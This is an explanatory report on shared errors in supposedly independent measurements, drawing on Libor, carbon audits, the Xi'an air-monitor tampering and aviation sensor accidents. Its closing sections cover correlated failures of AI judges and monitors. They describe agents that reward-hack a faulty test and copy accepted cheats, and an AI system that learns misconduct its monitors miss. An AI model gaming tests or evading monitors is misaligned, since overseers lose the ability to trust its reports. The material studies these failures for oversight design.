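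To find the source, scientists needed instruments closer to it. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, where the CFC-11 concentration jumps when polluted air arrives. They traced the air backwards with weather models and concluded that eastern China was emitting about 7 thousand tonnes a year more than before 2013, mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. The rest may have come from places with no station downwind. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had contacted Chinese foam makers, many of whom said they were using CFC-11. By 2019, after the Chinese government acted against illegal producers, global emissions had fallen back to near their earlier level.

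The global network's measurements showed that the production reports didn't account for the gas in the air, but not whose report was false. Data from the two island stations narrowed the source down to a region, and people on the ground found factories. Similarly, a plant can expect a distant instrument that the operator can't influence to be good for detection, but somebody will usually have to go closer to identify the cause.

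### Owners who gain from the same error

Carbon credits show how separate companies can all prefer the same false result. A project that protects a forest, for example, sells credits for the emissions it claims to prevent. An auditor checks the claim, but the project's developer chooses and pays the auditor. Coglianese and Giles argued in *Science* in 2025 that auditors hired this way can't guarantee the credits (reported in Energy Connects' *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets*, 2025). They looked at 95 projects registered with Verra, a large standards organisation. According to Drilled, 21 of Verra's 33 approved auditors took part in 305 audits of these projects without correcting the excess credits.

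Verra also earns fees on the credits, so it has little reason to want fewer of them. In Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025), Giles said that everybody involved "has the same interest". Verra replied in *Beyond the Headlines* that the argument rests on a misunderstanding of how third-party auditing works. The Gujarat results count against Verra's reply, since the same firms reported differently when the client stopped choosing and paying them. But the study of 95 projects included only ones with inflated credits, so it doesn't show how often auditors are right.

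Libor, once the most important interest rate in finance, failed even though each of its sources had a different owner. It was supposed to be the rate at which large banks could borrow from one another. In 2008, 16 banks each submitted a US dollar rate every day. The calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest rates and averaged the rest, to limit the influence of any one bank.

It limited that influence but did not remove it. Suppose the 16 figures are one basis point (0.01 percentage points) apart, and the highest bank lowers its figure until it is below all the others. The calculation excludes that bank's figure both before and after the change. But a low figure moves into the middle eight and a high one moves out, so the average falls by one basis point. On a three-month contract for $10 billion, this is worth $250,000.

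The banks held many such contracts. When the UK's Financial Services Authority fined Barclays in 2012, it counted at least 257 requests from the bank's traders for submissions that would suit them, to Libor or to its euro equivalent. Some of the requests came from traders at other banks. A broker could also influence several banks at once. US regulators found that one at the firm ICAP had sent banks a daily list of suggested rates, skewed to help a client, and that some banks appeared to copy it. (Courts later overturned the convictions of several individual traders, but the banks' settlements stand.)

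Much of the error arose without collusion. During the financial crisis, a bank that admitted to paying a high rate looked weak, so every bank had a reason to report a low one. The organisers published each bank's figure by name on the same day, which made it easy for a bank to stay close to the others. Barclays lowered its submissions partly because it didn't want to stand out. Comparing sixteen banks' figures reveals very little when all the banks want the same error.

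In May 2008 *The Wall Street Journal* compared the borrowing costs that banks reported for Libor with a different kind of measurement, the price of insurance against each bank's default. Several banks were reporting much lower costs than the insurance prices implied, and the people who set those prices stood to lose money if they were wrong. The comparison detected a discrepancy but couldn't identify its cause, since a disturbed market could also have produced it. The banks' own emails and chat messages showed that the cause was tampering. Regulators later replaced Libor with rates based mostly on actual transactions.

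### Honest readings that follow earlier ones

Scientists who measure physical constants have little to gain from a wrong answer, but they can see what others have published. Between 1928 and 1941, physicists using two different techniques published several values for the speed of light close to 299,775 km/s. In 1941 Raymond Birge, who compiled the accepted constants, recommended 299,776 with an uncertainty of 4. After the war, microwave and radar measurements gave values about 16 km/s higher. The true value is 299,792, so Birge's error was four times his stated uncertainty.

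Henrion and Fischhoff, in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), found the same overconfidence in the histories of several other constants. One likely cause is that physicists recheck the apparatus when a result is far from the accepted value, and often find something to correct, but stop checking and publish when it agrees. The published values then end up closer together than the experiments justify, even though nobody lies. The record can't prove that this happened with the speed of light, because an experimental error common to several laboratories would look the same.

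Richard Feynman told a similar, simplified story about the charge of the electron. Robert Millikan's 1913 value was about 0.6% too low because he had used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. In Feynman's account, later values crept upwards in small steps because physicists were reluctant to publish anything far from Millikan's. But around 1930 a different method, which used X-rays and crystals, gave a clearly higher charge, which led physicists to remeasure the viscosity of air.

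Physicists now often hide the answer from themselves until they finish the analysis. In a Fermilab experiment on the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, two people outside the team shifted the frequency of the main clock by a secret amount. Without that number, the team couldn't tell whether its result agreed with earlier ones. The team completed the analysis, agreed to accept whatever result came out, and in 2021 opened the envelope containing the number.

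The chimney's owners would face the same temptation, because everyone knows the permit allows 100 kg/h. A technician may recalibrate after a reading of 104 kg/h but would accept a reading of 97. To prevent this, someone outside the team could multiply the raw data by a secret factor between 0.8 and 1.2, and reveal the factor only after the technicians have made their corrections.

### What to require of the three owners

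The operator shouldn't choose or pay anyone who measures its emissions. Instrument A doesn't meet this standard, because the operator's contractor owns it. It would be better if all plants paid into a fund and a separate body used it to pay a contractor assigned at random. The university that runs C may need the same protection if the operator also funds its research.

Paying the owners separately doesn't remove every shared interest. A high reading from B might embarrass a regulator that approved the AI system, and a university that helped design the system would be in the same position as the operator. Before appointing an owner, the parties should ask what it would lose if the plant were found to be over the limit. At least one owner should lose nothing, and ideally one would benefit from finding a violation, as a neighbouring town might.

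The owners also shouldn't see each other's readings before they commit to their own. Exchanging hashes is enough to ensure this, but it won't stop them from agreeing on a figure in advance. The European Commission has had some success against such agreements by rewarding the first cartel member to confess. UBS, for example, avoided a fine of about €2.5 billion in 2013 by revealing cartels in yen Libor. A plant's contracts could offer the same deal, so that each owner has to worry about another reporting the scheme first.

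Finally, a false reading has to cost more than it earns. Suppose an owner gains g by falsifying one reading. An outside team repeats a share p of the readings, a repeat exposes the falsehood with probability q, and the penalty is F. Falsifying doesn't pay on average if

p × q × F > g.

If 20% of readings are repeated, as in Gujarat, and each repeat has an even chance of exposing a false reading, F has to be more than ten times g. An owner who falsifies 22 readings then has about a 90% chance of being caught at least once, if the repeats are independent. An owner who falsifies readings only on the worst few days of the year will probably escape, so the team should schedule more of its repeats for times when emissions are likely to be high. It mustn't announce them, or the AI system and the owner can both prepare.

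The penalty must depend on the outside team's measurement, not on disagreement among the three owners. If the plant fined whichever owner disagreed with the other two, all three would learn to report what they expected the others to report, and an owner with the only accurate instrument would be fined. The outside team also needs to interpret the data itself, because owners who rely on the same AI model can make the same errors without communicating.

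## Physical influences that corrupt every instrument at once

Three owners who never communicate can still report the same false figure if the same physical influence affects all their instruments. The remedy depends on where the influence enters, which can be through the sensors' surroundings, a sampling path, maintenance work, the weather, or an outside time or position signal. Four of the five main cases below come from aviation, because aircraft carry several copies of each important instrument and official investigators publish what went wrong.

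### Cleaner air at the sampler than in the city

In February 2016 a government air-quality station in the Chang'an district of Xi'an, China, moved to the roof of a university building. It was one of 13 state-controlled stations in the city and sent hourly readings to a national centre. The environment ministry had hired a Wuhan company to maintain it, and district officials were not allowed inside. During the move, an official named Li got hold of the key and memorised the password to the monitors, according to a summary of the court case on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law. He and his colleagues then stuffed the samplers with cotton, which filtered out dust before it reached the detectors. *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi'an Air Pollution Readings* (Caixin Global, 2018) reports that they did this 24 times in about a month. Li testified that his director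 had told staff "to do whatever it takes to push down pollution readings".

Strictly speaking, the officials tampered with the instrument itself, because a sampler's intake is part of it. They could have had the same effect without a key by spraying water into the air around the station. Both methods clean the air that reaches the sampler without cleaning the rest of the city's air.

Readings from nearby stations exposed the tampering. On the evening of 5 March, the station's reading for PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) fell from 361 to 213 in three hours, while the average at nearby stations rose from 316 to 361. The next afternoon, the station's reading jumped from 188 to 426 within an hour, while readings nearby hardly changed. The national centre noticed the low figures in a routine audit, and a court later jailed five people for between 15 and 22 months.

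Stations a few kilometres apart don't normally read the same, so comparing their levels would require a wide margin. At the start of that evening, the Chang'an station read higher than its neighbours. The court relied instead on how the readings changed, because dust levels across a city tend to rise and fall together. This method works only if most of the neighbouring stations have not been tampered with. Caixin Global's *Seven Imprisoned for Stuffing Cotton Into Air Pollution Monitors to Skew Readings* (2017) reports that two former heads of district offices were among those jailed, so at least one other district was probably involved.

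Either separate ownership or a different measuring method could have stopped the cotton. The ministry's contractor was already the owner on paper, but the officials had a key. A lock they couldn't open would have kept them out. A monitor that shines light through open air has no intake to block. Neither remedy would work against a water spray that cleaned the air over the whole roof, because every instrument there would correctly measure the cleaned air. Detecting the spray would take an instrument some distance away. Using different physics isn't a complete defence in other settings either. Researchers have found single physical objects that can mislead cameras and laser scanners at the same time.

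### Why a second display is not a second instrument

An aircraft's altimeter measures air pressure, which falls as the aircraft climbs. Air reaches the altimeter through small holes in the fuselage called static ports. The airspeed indicator also uses static ports, and compares their pressure with the pressure in a forward-facing tube called the pitot probe.

On 2 October 1996 an Aeroperú Boeing 757 took off from Lima with masking tape over some of its static ports. Maintenance staff had taped the ports to protect them while cleaning and polishing the aircraft, and nobody had removed the tape. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1996), the aircraft had three sets of airspeed and altitude indicators, with separate pitot probes and ports on both sides of the fuselage. Tape covered three ports on the left side, and all three sets gave wrong readings.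 A partly blocked port delays the pressure change, so an altimeter reads too low in a climb and too high in a descent. The captain's altimeter read about 9,500 feet when the aircraft hit the Pacific.

The pilots noticed the trouble immediately after take-off and asked the controllers in Lima for help. It was dark, and they were soon over the sea. According to *B752, en-route, vicinity Chancay Peru, 1996*, a summary of the official investigation on the aviation safety website SKYbrary, a controller told them they were at about 10,000 feet, which matched their altimeter. *Accident of the Boeing 757-200 Aircraft*, by Peru's Accident Investigation Board, puts the impact at about 1:11 in the morning, 48 nautical miles from Lima's radio beacon.

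The controller's altitude reading was bound to match the one in the cockpit because both came from the aircraft. Controllers' radar finds an aircraft's distance and direction, but the altitude on the screen comes from the aircraft's transponder, a radio that sends out the altitude calculated by the aircraft's own air data system. The controller was therefore reading the aircraft's false altitude back to its pilots. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist who followed the investigation, linked the start of the descent to this false report.

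The aircraft also had a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the surface and doesn't use air pressure. It worked throughout, as did the system that repeatedly warned that the aircraft was too low. SKYbrary reports that the captain took the warnings to be false because they contradicted the pressure altimeter, whose reading the controller had confirmed several times. The controller's figure was the same measurement as the altimeter's, so it wasn't independent confirmation. All 70 people on board died.

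When the pilots reported an airspeed of 370 knots, the controller told them their speed over the ground was 220. Unlike the figure his screen copied from the aircraft, this one was an independent check. Radar calculates ground speed from the aircraft's changing position, so the tape couldn't affect it, and wind could hardly explain such a large difference.

The aircraft already carried an instrument that used a different method, and the pilots would have saved the aircraft if they had trusted it. Separate ownership didn't help. The controllers worked for another organisation, used their own equipment and had no reason to deceive anyone, but their equipment displayed the altitude without measuring it. The pilots also asked for another aircraft to help, which would have been a real second instrument because it had its own static ports. The controllers arranged one, but the Boeing hit the sea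 before it arrived.

### The same trap in 2025

On 14 March 2025 a Cessna business jet flying from Limoges to Paris came close to repeating the accident. *Preliminary report concerning the Serious incident to the CESSNA Citation 525 CJ1* (2025), from France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, describes the flight. The aircraft had two independent air data systems, one for each pilot, and a standby altimeter connected to the co-pilot's system. During cruise, the captain's display showed 18,000 feet, the co-pilot's reportedly showed about 12,600, and the standby showed somewhat more than the co-pilot's. The pilots asked a controller, who saw them at 18,000 feet.

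The transponder was taking its altitude from the captain's system, and later tests found that system's computer at fault. The captain also looked for a satellite altitude on the navigation screen but read a pressure altitude there by mistake. The pilots then compared the time they had taken to reach 18,000 feet with their estimate, and the two differed by only a minute. They concluded that the co-pilot's display was wrong and switched both displays to the captain's computer. This removed the disagreement, which had been their only warning. About half an hour later, with the displays showing 9,000 feet, the terrain alarm, which used the radio altimeter, sounded at about 700 feet above the ground. The captain climbed and landed safely.

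Several safety systems depended on the same false altitude. The controllers' alarm for aircraft close to the ground and the collision alarms on the ground and in the air all use the altitude from the transponder. BEA recalls a 2010 case in which a leak in a static line put a small aircraft at the same level as an Air France Airbus. The crews estimated that they passed 15 to 30 metres apart horizontally and about 100 feet vertically. Neither the controllers' systems nor those on board detected the danger.

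Since 2010, French controllers have had instructions to tell pilots who doubt their altitude that air traffic control can't check it. The two controllers who handled the Cessna's first request had read the current version but couldn't remember it. A controller near Paris, who had seen a similar case in training the year before, warned the pilots not to use the altitude on his screen, but by then the pilots had seen that they were too low.

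### One cleaning job, two frozen sensors

On 27 November 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea off Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. XL Airways Germany was about to return the leased aircraft to Air New Zealand, so the crew was checking its systems in flight. One check involved the angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that turn with the airflow and show how steeply it meets the wing. If the angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls, meaning it loses much of its lift. The A320 has three of these sensors, and its computers use them to prevent stalls.

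Three days earlier, maintenance technicians had rinsed the aircraft. AIN's *A320 Accident Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010) reports that they hadn't protected the sensors properly and that water got into two of them. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, explains in its account of the accident that the water froze at high altitude. According to the BEA, sensors 1 and 2 didn't move again after that. Together they outvoted the third sensor, which was still correct.

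The crew then slowed the aircraft to check that the protection would act. According to SKYbrary's *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*, it didn't act at the speed where they could have expected it to. They kept slowing until the aircraft stalled, and they didn't recover.

All three sensors might well have passed a check on the ground, because the water did no harm until it froze. Likewise, calibrating an industrial plant's instruments in warm weather is weak evidence of how they will behave in freezing weather.

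Using different instruments and giving them separate owners could both have helped here. Pilots can calculate roughly how slowly an aircraft can fly from its weight. Pressure probes measure airspeed, and the water in the vanes didn't affect them. If the crew had agreed to stop the test at a calculated speed, the airspeed indicator would have served as a check on the vanes. Separate ownership would have helped only if it covered each sensor's surroundings, since the technicians were washing the aircraft rather than working on the vanes, and an owner responsible only for the vanes might not have heard about the washing.

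The tape on the Aeroperú aircraft was also left over from cleaning. The NTSB urged the US aviation regulator to require brightly coloured covers with warning flags in place of plain tape. Plants could take the same cheap precaution with anything that temporarily covers or isolates an instrument. It would make these things less likely to be left in place by mistake, but it wouldn't stop deliberate tampering.

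### Ice that reached every speed probe

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked its pitot probes while it was cruising at 35,000 feet. The BEA's *Final Report* (2012) begins its sequence of causes with a temporary disagreement between the measured speeds. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight control system then rejected the air data, as designed, and the autopilot disconnected.

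So the comparison detected the false readings, but there was no good speed reading left to use instead. The pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft by hand, with fewer automatic protections. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the BEA's finding that "inappropriate control inputs" then destabilised the flight path. The BEA also found that the crew hadn't connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure meant for it.

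Presumably, the speeds disagreed because the ice didn't affect every probe in the same way at the same moment. If it had, all the probes would have given the same false speed and the comparison wouldn't have raised an alarm. Identical sensors are especially vulnerable to weather because it can make them all fail in the same way. The ice corrupted the readings without anyone needing to reach the probes or know how they worked.

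The ice would have blocked a regulator's pitot probe as readily as the airline's, so separate ownership would have made no difference. A different kind of instrument would have helped, such as a satellite receiver, which measures speed over the ground without using air pressure. Pilots can also set a nose angle and engine power that they know will keep the aircraft at a safe speed. The Peruvian investigators had recommended in 1996 that Boeing give more weight to training in this method. It doesn't give the crew their exact speed, but it gives them time to wait for the probes to clear.

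The accident shows that an alarm from a comparator isn't enough. Its designers have to decide in advance what the plant will do when all the readings become doubtful together, such as reducing the fuel to a level at which emissions would be safe under any plausible conditions. Operators should practise this, because they will have to do it when most of their screens are wrong.

### Satellite signals that many owners share

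Satellite navigation gives aircraft, ships and much industrial equipment their position and the time. The signals are weak, so a transmitter on the ground can overpower them. *Jamming* drowns out the signals, which mostly causes missing readings. *Spoofing* broadcasts counterfeit signals, so receivers report a false position or time, sometimes without any warning in the cockpit. These false readings can agree with each other.

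The International Air Transport Association (IATA) collects recorded flight data from more than 300 operators. According to its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights rose from 28.1 in 2021 to 39.9 in 2023 and 57.1 in 2025. The 2025 figure is provisional, and most of the rise since 2023 came in 2024. Incident reports grew faster, with jamming reports rising 67% and spoofing reports 193% from 2023 to 2025 (IATA, 2026). More diligent reporting could explain some of that growth, but recorded losses also rose 43% over the same two years.

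Separate ownership gives almost no protection against a physical influence that reaches every instrument at once. GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* describes a report by Sweden and five neighbouring countries, which counted nearly 123,000 disrupted flights in the Baltic region between January and April 2025 and traced the interference to Russian territory. The flights belonged to 365 airlines, and in April the interference affected more than 27% of the region's flights.

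A smaller case shows how having different kinds of instruments can help. On the evening of 9 November 2026, aircraft over the Netherlands and the countries around it lost reliable satellite positions for about 20 minutes. UA.News' *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026) puts the number affected at about 80, while IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) puts it at around 50. Dutch air traffic control thinks jamming is the likely cause, and the authorities are investigating. Seven of the aircraft were approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, and all landed safely with help from controllers and other navigation systems. An aircraft that can't make a satellite-based approach can, for instance, follow radio beams from transmitters beside the runway.

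These alternatives remain available only if somebody pays for them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency listed 43 affected regions of airspace for the week to 25 November 2026, and it advises air navigation providers to keep their ground-based radio aids working (EASA 2026). Receivers that use several satellite systems are a weaker remedy because the same interference can affect all of those systems, just as a fault in a shared sampling pipe can affect two different brands of analyser. These receivers are more reliable in ordinary use, but IATA cautions that airlines should check how well they cope with interference across the whole range of satellite frequencies.

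A false satellite position can also corrupt an inertial navigation system, which calculates position from the aircraft's own movements and needs no outside signal. The inertial system's errors grow with time, so many aircraft correct it with satellite data. EASA lists deviations in these combined positions among the possible symptoms of spoofing. The correction usually makes the inertial system more accurate, but it also makes the system less useful for detecting a false satellite position. Similarly, an instrument at a plant would be a weaker check on another if its owner routinely adjusted it to match.

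The effects can outlast the interference. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, published an analysis of 397 transatlantic flights that had encountered spoofing over the Black Sea (ICAO (2026)). About 10% of them were still broadcasting the worst possible rating for position quality when they reached oceanic airspace on the other side of Europe. An instrument that has received false signals shouldn't be relied on again until its owner has checked it, even if the interference has stopped.

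Pilots rarely report these incidents, so automatic detection matters. The reporting rate was between 2.6% and 8.1% in the months to May 2026, according to monitoring data in the same ICAO material. EASA looks for spoofing by calculating the speed an aircraft would have needed to get from one reported position to the next. If that speed is physically impossible, at least one of the positions is probably false. This check needs only one instrument and some knowledge of how fast the real quantity can change. A plant could use it too, since a furnace can't halve its emissions in a few seconds.

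### The five entry points at the chimney

A, B and C differ in method and have different owners, but some influences could still reach more than one of them.

| Entry point | Example at the plant | Instruments affected | Best remaining check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Steam drifts across the optical beam | C | A and B |
| Sampling path | Gas escapes through a vent before it reaches the stack | A and C | B |
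| Maintenance | One firm cleans around every instrument during a shutdown | Possibly all three | None, unless the work is staggered |
| Weather | Freezing fog | C, and perhaps A | B |
| Time signal | Someone spoofs satellite time | A | B and C |

The sampling path is the most serious problem. A samples gas inside the stack and C measures the plume above it, so neither measures gas that leaves the building another way. If the permit covers everything the plant emits, a bypass vent under the AI system's control could make both instruments read low. Suppose the plant emits 140 kg/h and 42 of that escapes through the vent. A and C then both report 98 kg/h, just inside the permit, and B reports 140. The difference between A and B gives an E of about 4.7, so the comparator raises an alarm, but a majority vote would reject B's reading, as it would with the shared data loggers. For this kind of escape,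 the plant has only two independent instruments. The regulator could put a sealed position switch on the vent or measure the pollutant in the air at the plant's fence.

Copied numbers can link instruments that look separate on a drawing of the pipes. B's calculation subtracts the material that the plant retains. If the regulator takes this figure from the operator's records, B's reading depends partly on the operator it is supposed to check. C needs a wind speed, and the university might use the plant's own wind gauge for convenience. An inspector should trace every number in each calculation back to the sensor that first measured it. If a control-room screen, a contractor's website and a regulator's dashboard all show A's reading, they count as one measurement.

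The owners should do maintenance in different months, so that a mistake on one instrument shows up as a disagreement with the other two, which nobody has touched that month. They should also be able to veto cleaning, painting and building work near their instruments. Otherwise, an AI system that writes the plant's work orders could decide who does this work, where and when.

Bad weather will affect these instruments differently, which is an advantage. If the pollutant dissolves in water, condensation in A's cold sampling line can make A read too low. Rain makes the feed heavier, so B reads too high unless the inspectors correct for moisture. The two errors push the readings apart and set off an alarm. In freezing fog, though, C can't help identify which reading is wrong.

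Only A takes its time from satellites, but mobile networks often do too, so jamming near the plant might also delay the data that B sends over its mobile link. The comparator would record this as a missing reading. A shifted clock is harder to notice. An ordinary quartz clock gains or loses perhaps a second or two a day, so A can keep good time without satellites through an interruption as short as the Dutch one. Its contractor should set it to reject any correction larger than the clock could have drifted, and to report the rejection to the other owners.

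## Shared errors when AI models interpret the readings

The three owners at the chimney might each use an AI model to decide whether an odd reading is a real emission or a fault to discard. The model then becomes part of the instrument, and owners who use the same model share its mistakes. The obvious remedy is for each owner to buy a model from a different company.

Whether this works matters even more for measurements of AI behaviour, because AI models now make many of them. *Judges* score other models' answers, *monitors* search an agent's actions for misconduct, and forecasters estimate how likely events are. Developers often give the same task to several models and treat their agreement as evidence that the answer is right.

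### Agreement above chance

Two good models agree most of the time simply because both are usually right. Suppose two monitors each classify the same 1,000 cases and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 810 cases and both wrong on 10, so they would agree on 820. Suppose they actually agree on 910, including 55 that both get wrong. Their agreement above chance, as a share of the most there could be, is

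(910 − 820) / (1,000 − 820) = 0.5.

A value of 0 means the two monitors' errors overlap no more than chance would explain, and 1 means they err on exactly the same cases. If all the errors are missed tampering, this second monitor cuts the misses from 100 to 55, whereas one with independent errors would cut them to 10.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure for multiple-choice questions in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their version counts two models as disagreeing when they choose different wrong answers, and it uses the probabilities each model gives to the options. For each option, the researchers multiply the two models' probabilities, then add up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would pick the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. The researchers then correct this sum for chance as above.

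They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Harder questions raised the overlap only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. But the correction assumes that an independent model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. In real exams some wrong options tempt nearly everyone, so part of the overlap may come from the questions.

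Similar mistakes also distort grading, because a judge that would have made the same mistake tends to mark it as correct. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without seeing the solutions. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. All nine judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after a correction for accuracy.

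### Whether a different company helps

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. For 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, while picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. For 349 models on a second leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

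They then estimated which shared traits raise this agreement. On Helm, coming from the same company added about 2 percentage points, while raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation added more than 13. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company added about 7 points, sharing a base architecture about 8, and higher accuracy about 5. Using models from different companies therefore helps, but an owner who picks the most accurate model from each company may lose more independence than the separate companies provide.

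Models from different companies can also be very similar. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Whatever the reason, a buyer who used both models would have had little more than one independent instrument, like a buyer who used sensors from the suppliers who put their own labels on the same circuit board.

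### What a panel of judges is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. They had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and the majority label counted as correct. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

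n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6.

When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors were independent, the rate would be about 0.02%. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, so the majority label may not always be correct. But even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent votes. Rewording the instructions hardly changed the result, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made the judges' errors more alike.

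The three most similar pairs all consisted of models from different companies. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.9 votes. Seven models with the original average correlation would have been worth about 2.1.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim repeated the exercise in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The models had to choose the better of two answers, and the table covers 400 such pairs. The small models are open-weight, so anyone can download them.

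| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Independent votes | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| All of the above | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Among the six leading models, errors correlated at 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among Google's three Gemini models, so sharing a company made almost no difference. The correlation between a leading model and a small one was 0.07. On this task, three leading models from three companies were therefore equivalent to between one and two independent instruments.

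The panel with the highest effective number of independent votes didn't have the most accurate majority, because the small models are often wrong. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel's majority was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0% for GPT, Claude and Grok.

Using a different type of AI model may not help with the most confident errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a cheaper, faster type of grading model. On the cheaper model's most confident mistakes, the language models repeated its wrong answer in 96% of verdicts, when about 50% was expected. The gap between the actual and expected rates was smaller across all its mistakes.

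### When a case is hard for everyone

Errors can correlate strongly even when models don't share a mistaken belief. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 settled yes-or-no forecasting questions. The error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The three pairs of models had error correlations of 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74. The models might have seen some of the outcomes in training, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with near-certainty. The average correlation barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.78.

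Spiro contrasts the models' error correlation of 0.77 with the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among human forecasters. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for both models in a pair, so an event that nobody could have foreseen counts as a shared error. If two forecasters' estimates scattered independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors would correlate at about 0.86 on questions that turn out yes half the time. The correlation of 0.77 therefore doesn't by itself show that the models share mistakes. All three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 points on average, which is better evidence.

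In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked four AI models to tell real photographs of things like damaged goods from fakes made by six image generators. Of the fakes, 38.8% fooled all four models. They calculate that this would be 9.9% if the models' errors were independent, but their calculation treats every fake as equally hard to detect. Using the models' average detection rate for each generator separately raises the expected figure to about 31%. Most of the gap between 9.9% and 38.8% therefore comes from a few generators whose fakes fooled nearly every model.

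That helps a court little, because the forger chooses the generator. On average, the models detected 5.9% of fakes from the hardest generator. Similarly, an AI system rewarded in training for passing its monitors might settle on the kinds of misconduct that all of them are poor at detecting.

People made different errors from the models. Correctness on each image correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 between models, but only at 0.26 to 0.34 between models and people. The 136 participants caught 48.5% of the fakes from the hardest generator. They also rejected more than a third of the real photographs, which none of the models ever did.

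### Predicting shared failures from ordinary text

It would be useful to know which models will fail together before anyone has collected a large set of cases with known answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict this from the models' ordinary writing. They collected about 190,000 replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran them through a file compressor, which shortens text by exploiting patterns in it. If C(x) is the compressed length of reply x, and C(xy) is the compressed length of x and y joined together, the distance between the two replies is

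(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

Suppose two replies each compress to 400 bytes. If they compress to 440 bytes together, the second adds little new information, and the distance between them is 0.1. If they compress to 780, the distance is 0.95. Tieman and Markou also scrambled the bytes of every reply and removed the part of the distance that the scrambled versions could explain. The remaining distance reflects the order of the text more than its mix of characters.

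They then gave the same models ten unrelated benchmarks and counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer. They corrected for chance, allowing for how tempting each question's wrong answers were to the other models. Pairs with a larger distance tended to share fewer wrong answers, with a partial rank association of −0.216. This measure uses only the order of the pairs and holds constant the models' accuracy and how similar their replies were in meaning. The association was negative on all ten benchmarks.

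The correlation is also weak. Squaring it suggests that the distance accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation in ranks, which is enough to help with a shortlist but not to certify that two monitors are independent. Without the scrambling step, a larger distance went with slightly more shared failure, so omitting that step could mislead a buyer. Tieman and Markou haven't yet tested whether panels chosen by this distance make better decisions.

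### How cheating spreads among agents

Models can also become more alike after deployment if they see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments, mostly with one OpenAI model, on programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents from writing code merely to satisfy a test, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it. In one experiment, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a record that listed a teammate's cheat as accepted, compared with 4% of agents whose record contained only honest work.

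An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. One likely reason is that the record still showed them a method that worked. A warning from an honest agent helped much more if it came before the cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label in the record, and 82% did when it was labeled as accepted.

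The spread of cheating had limits. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, but the effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

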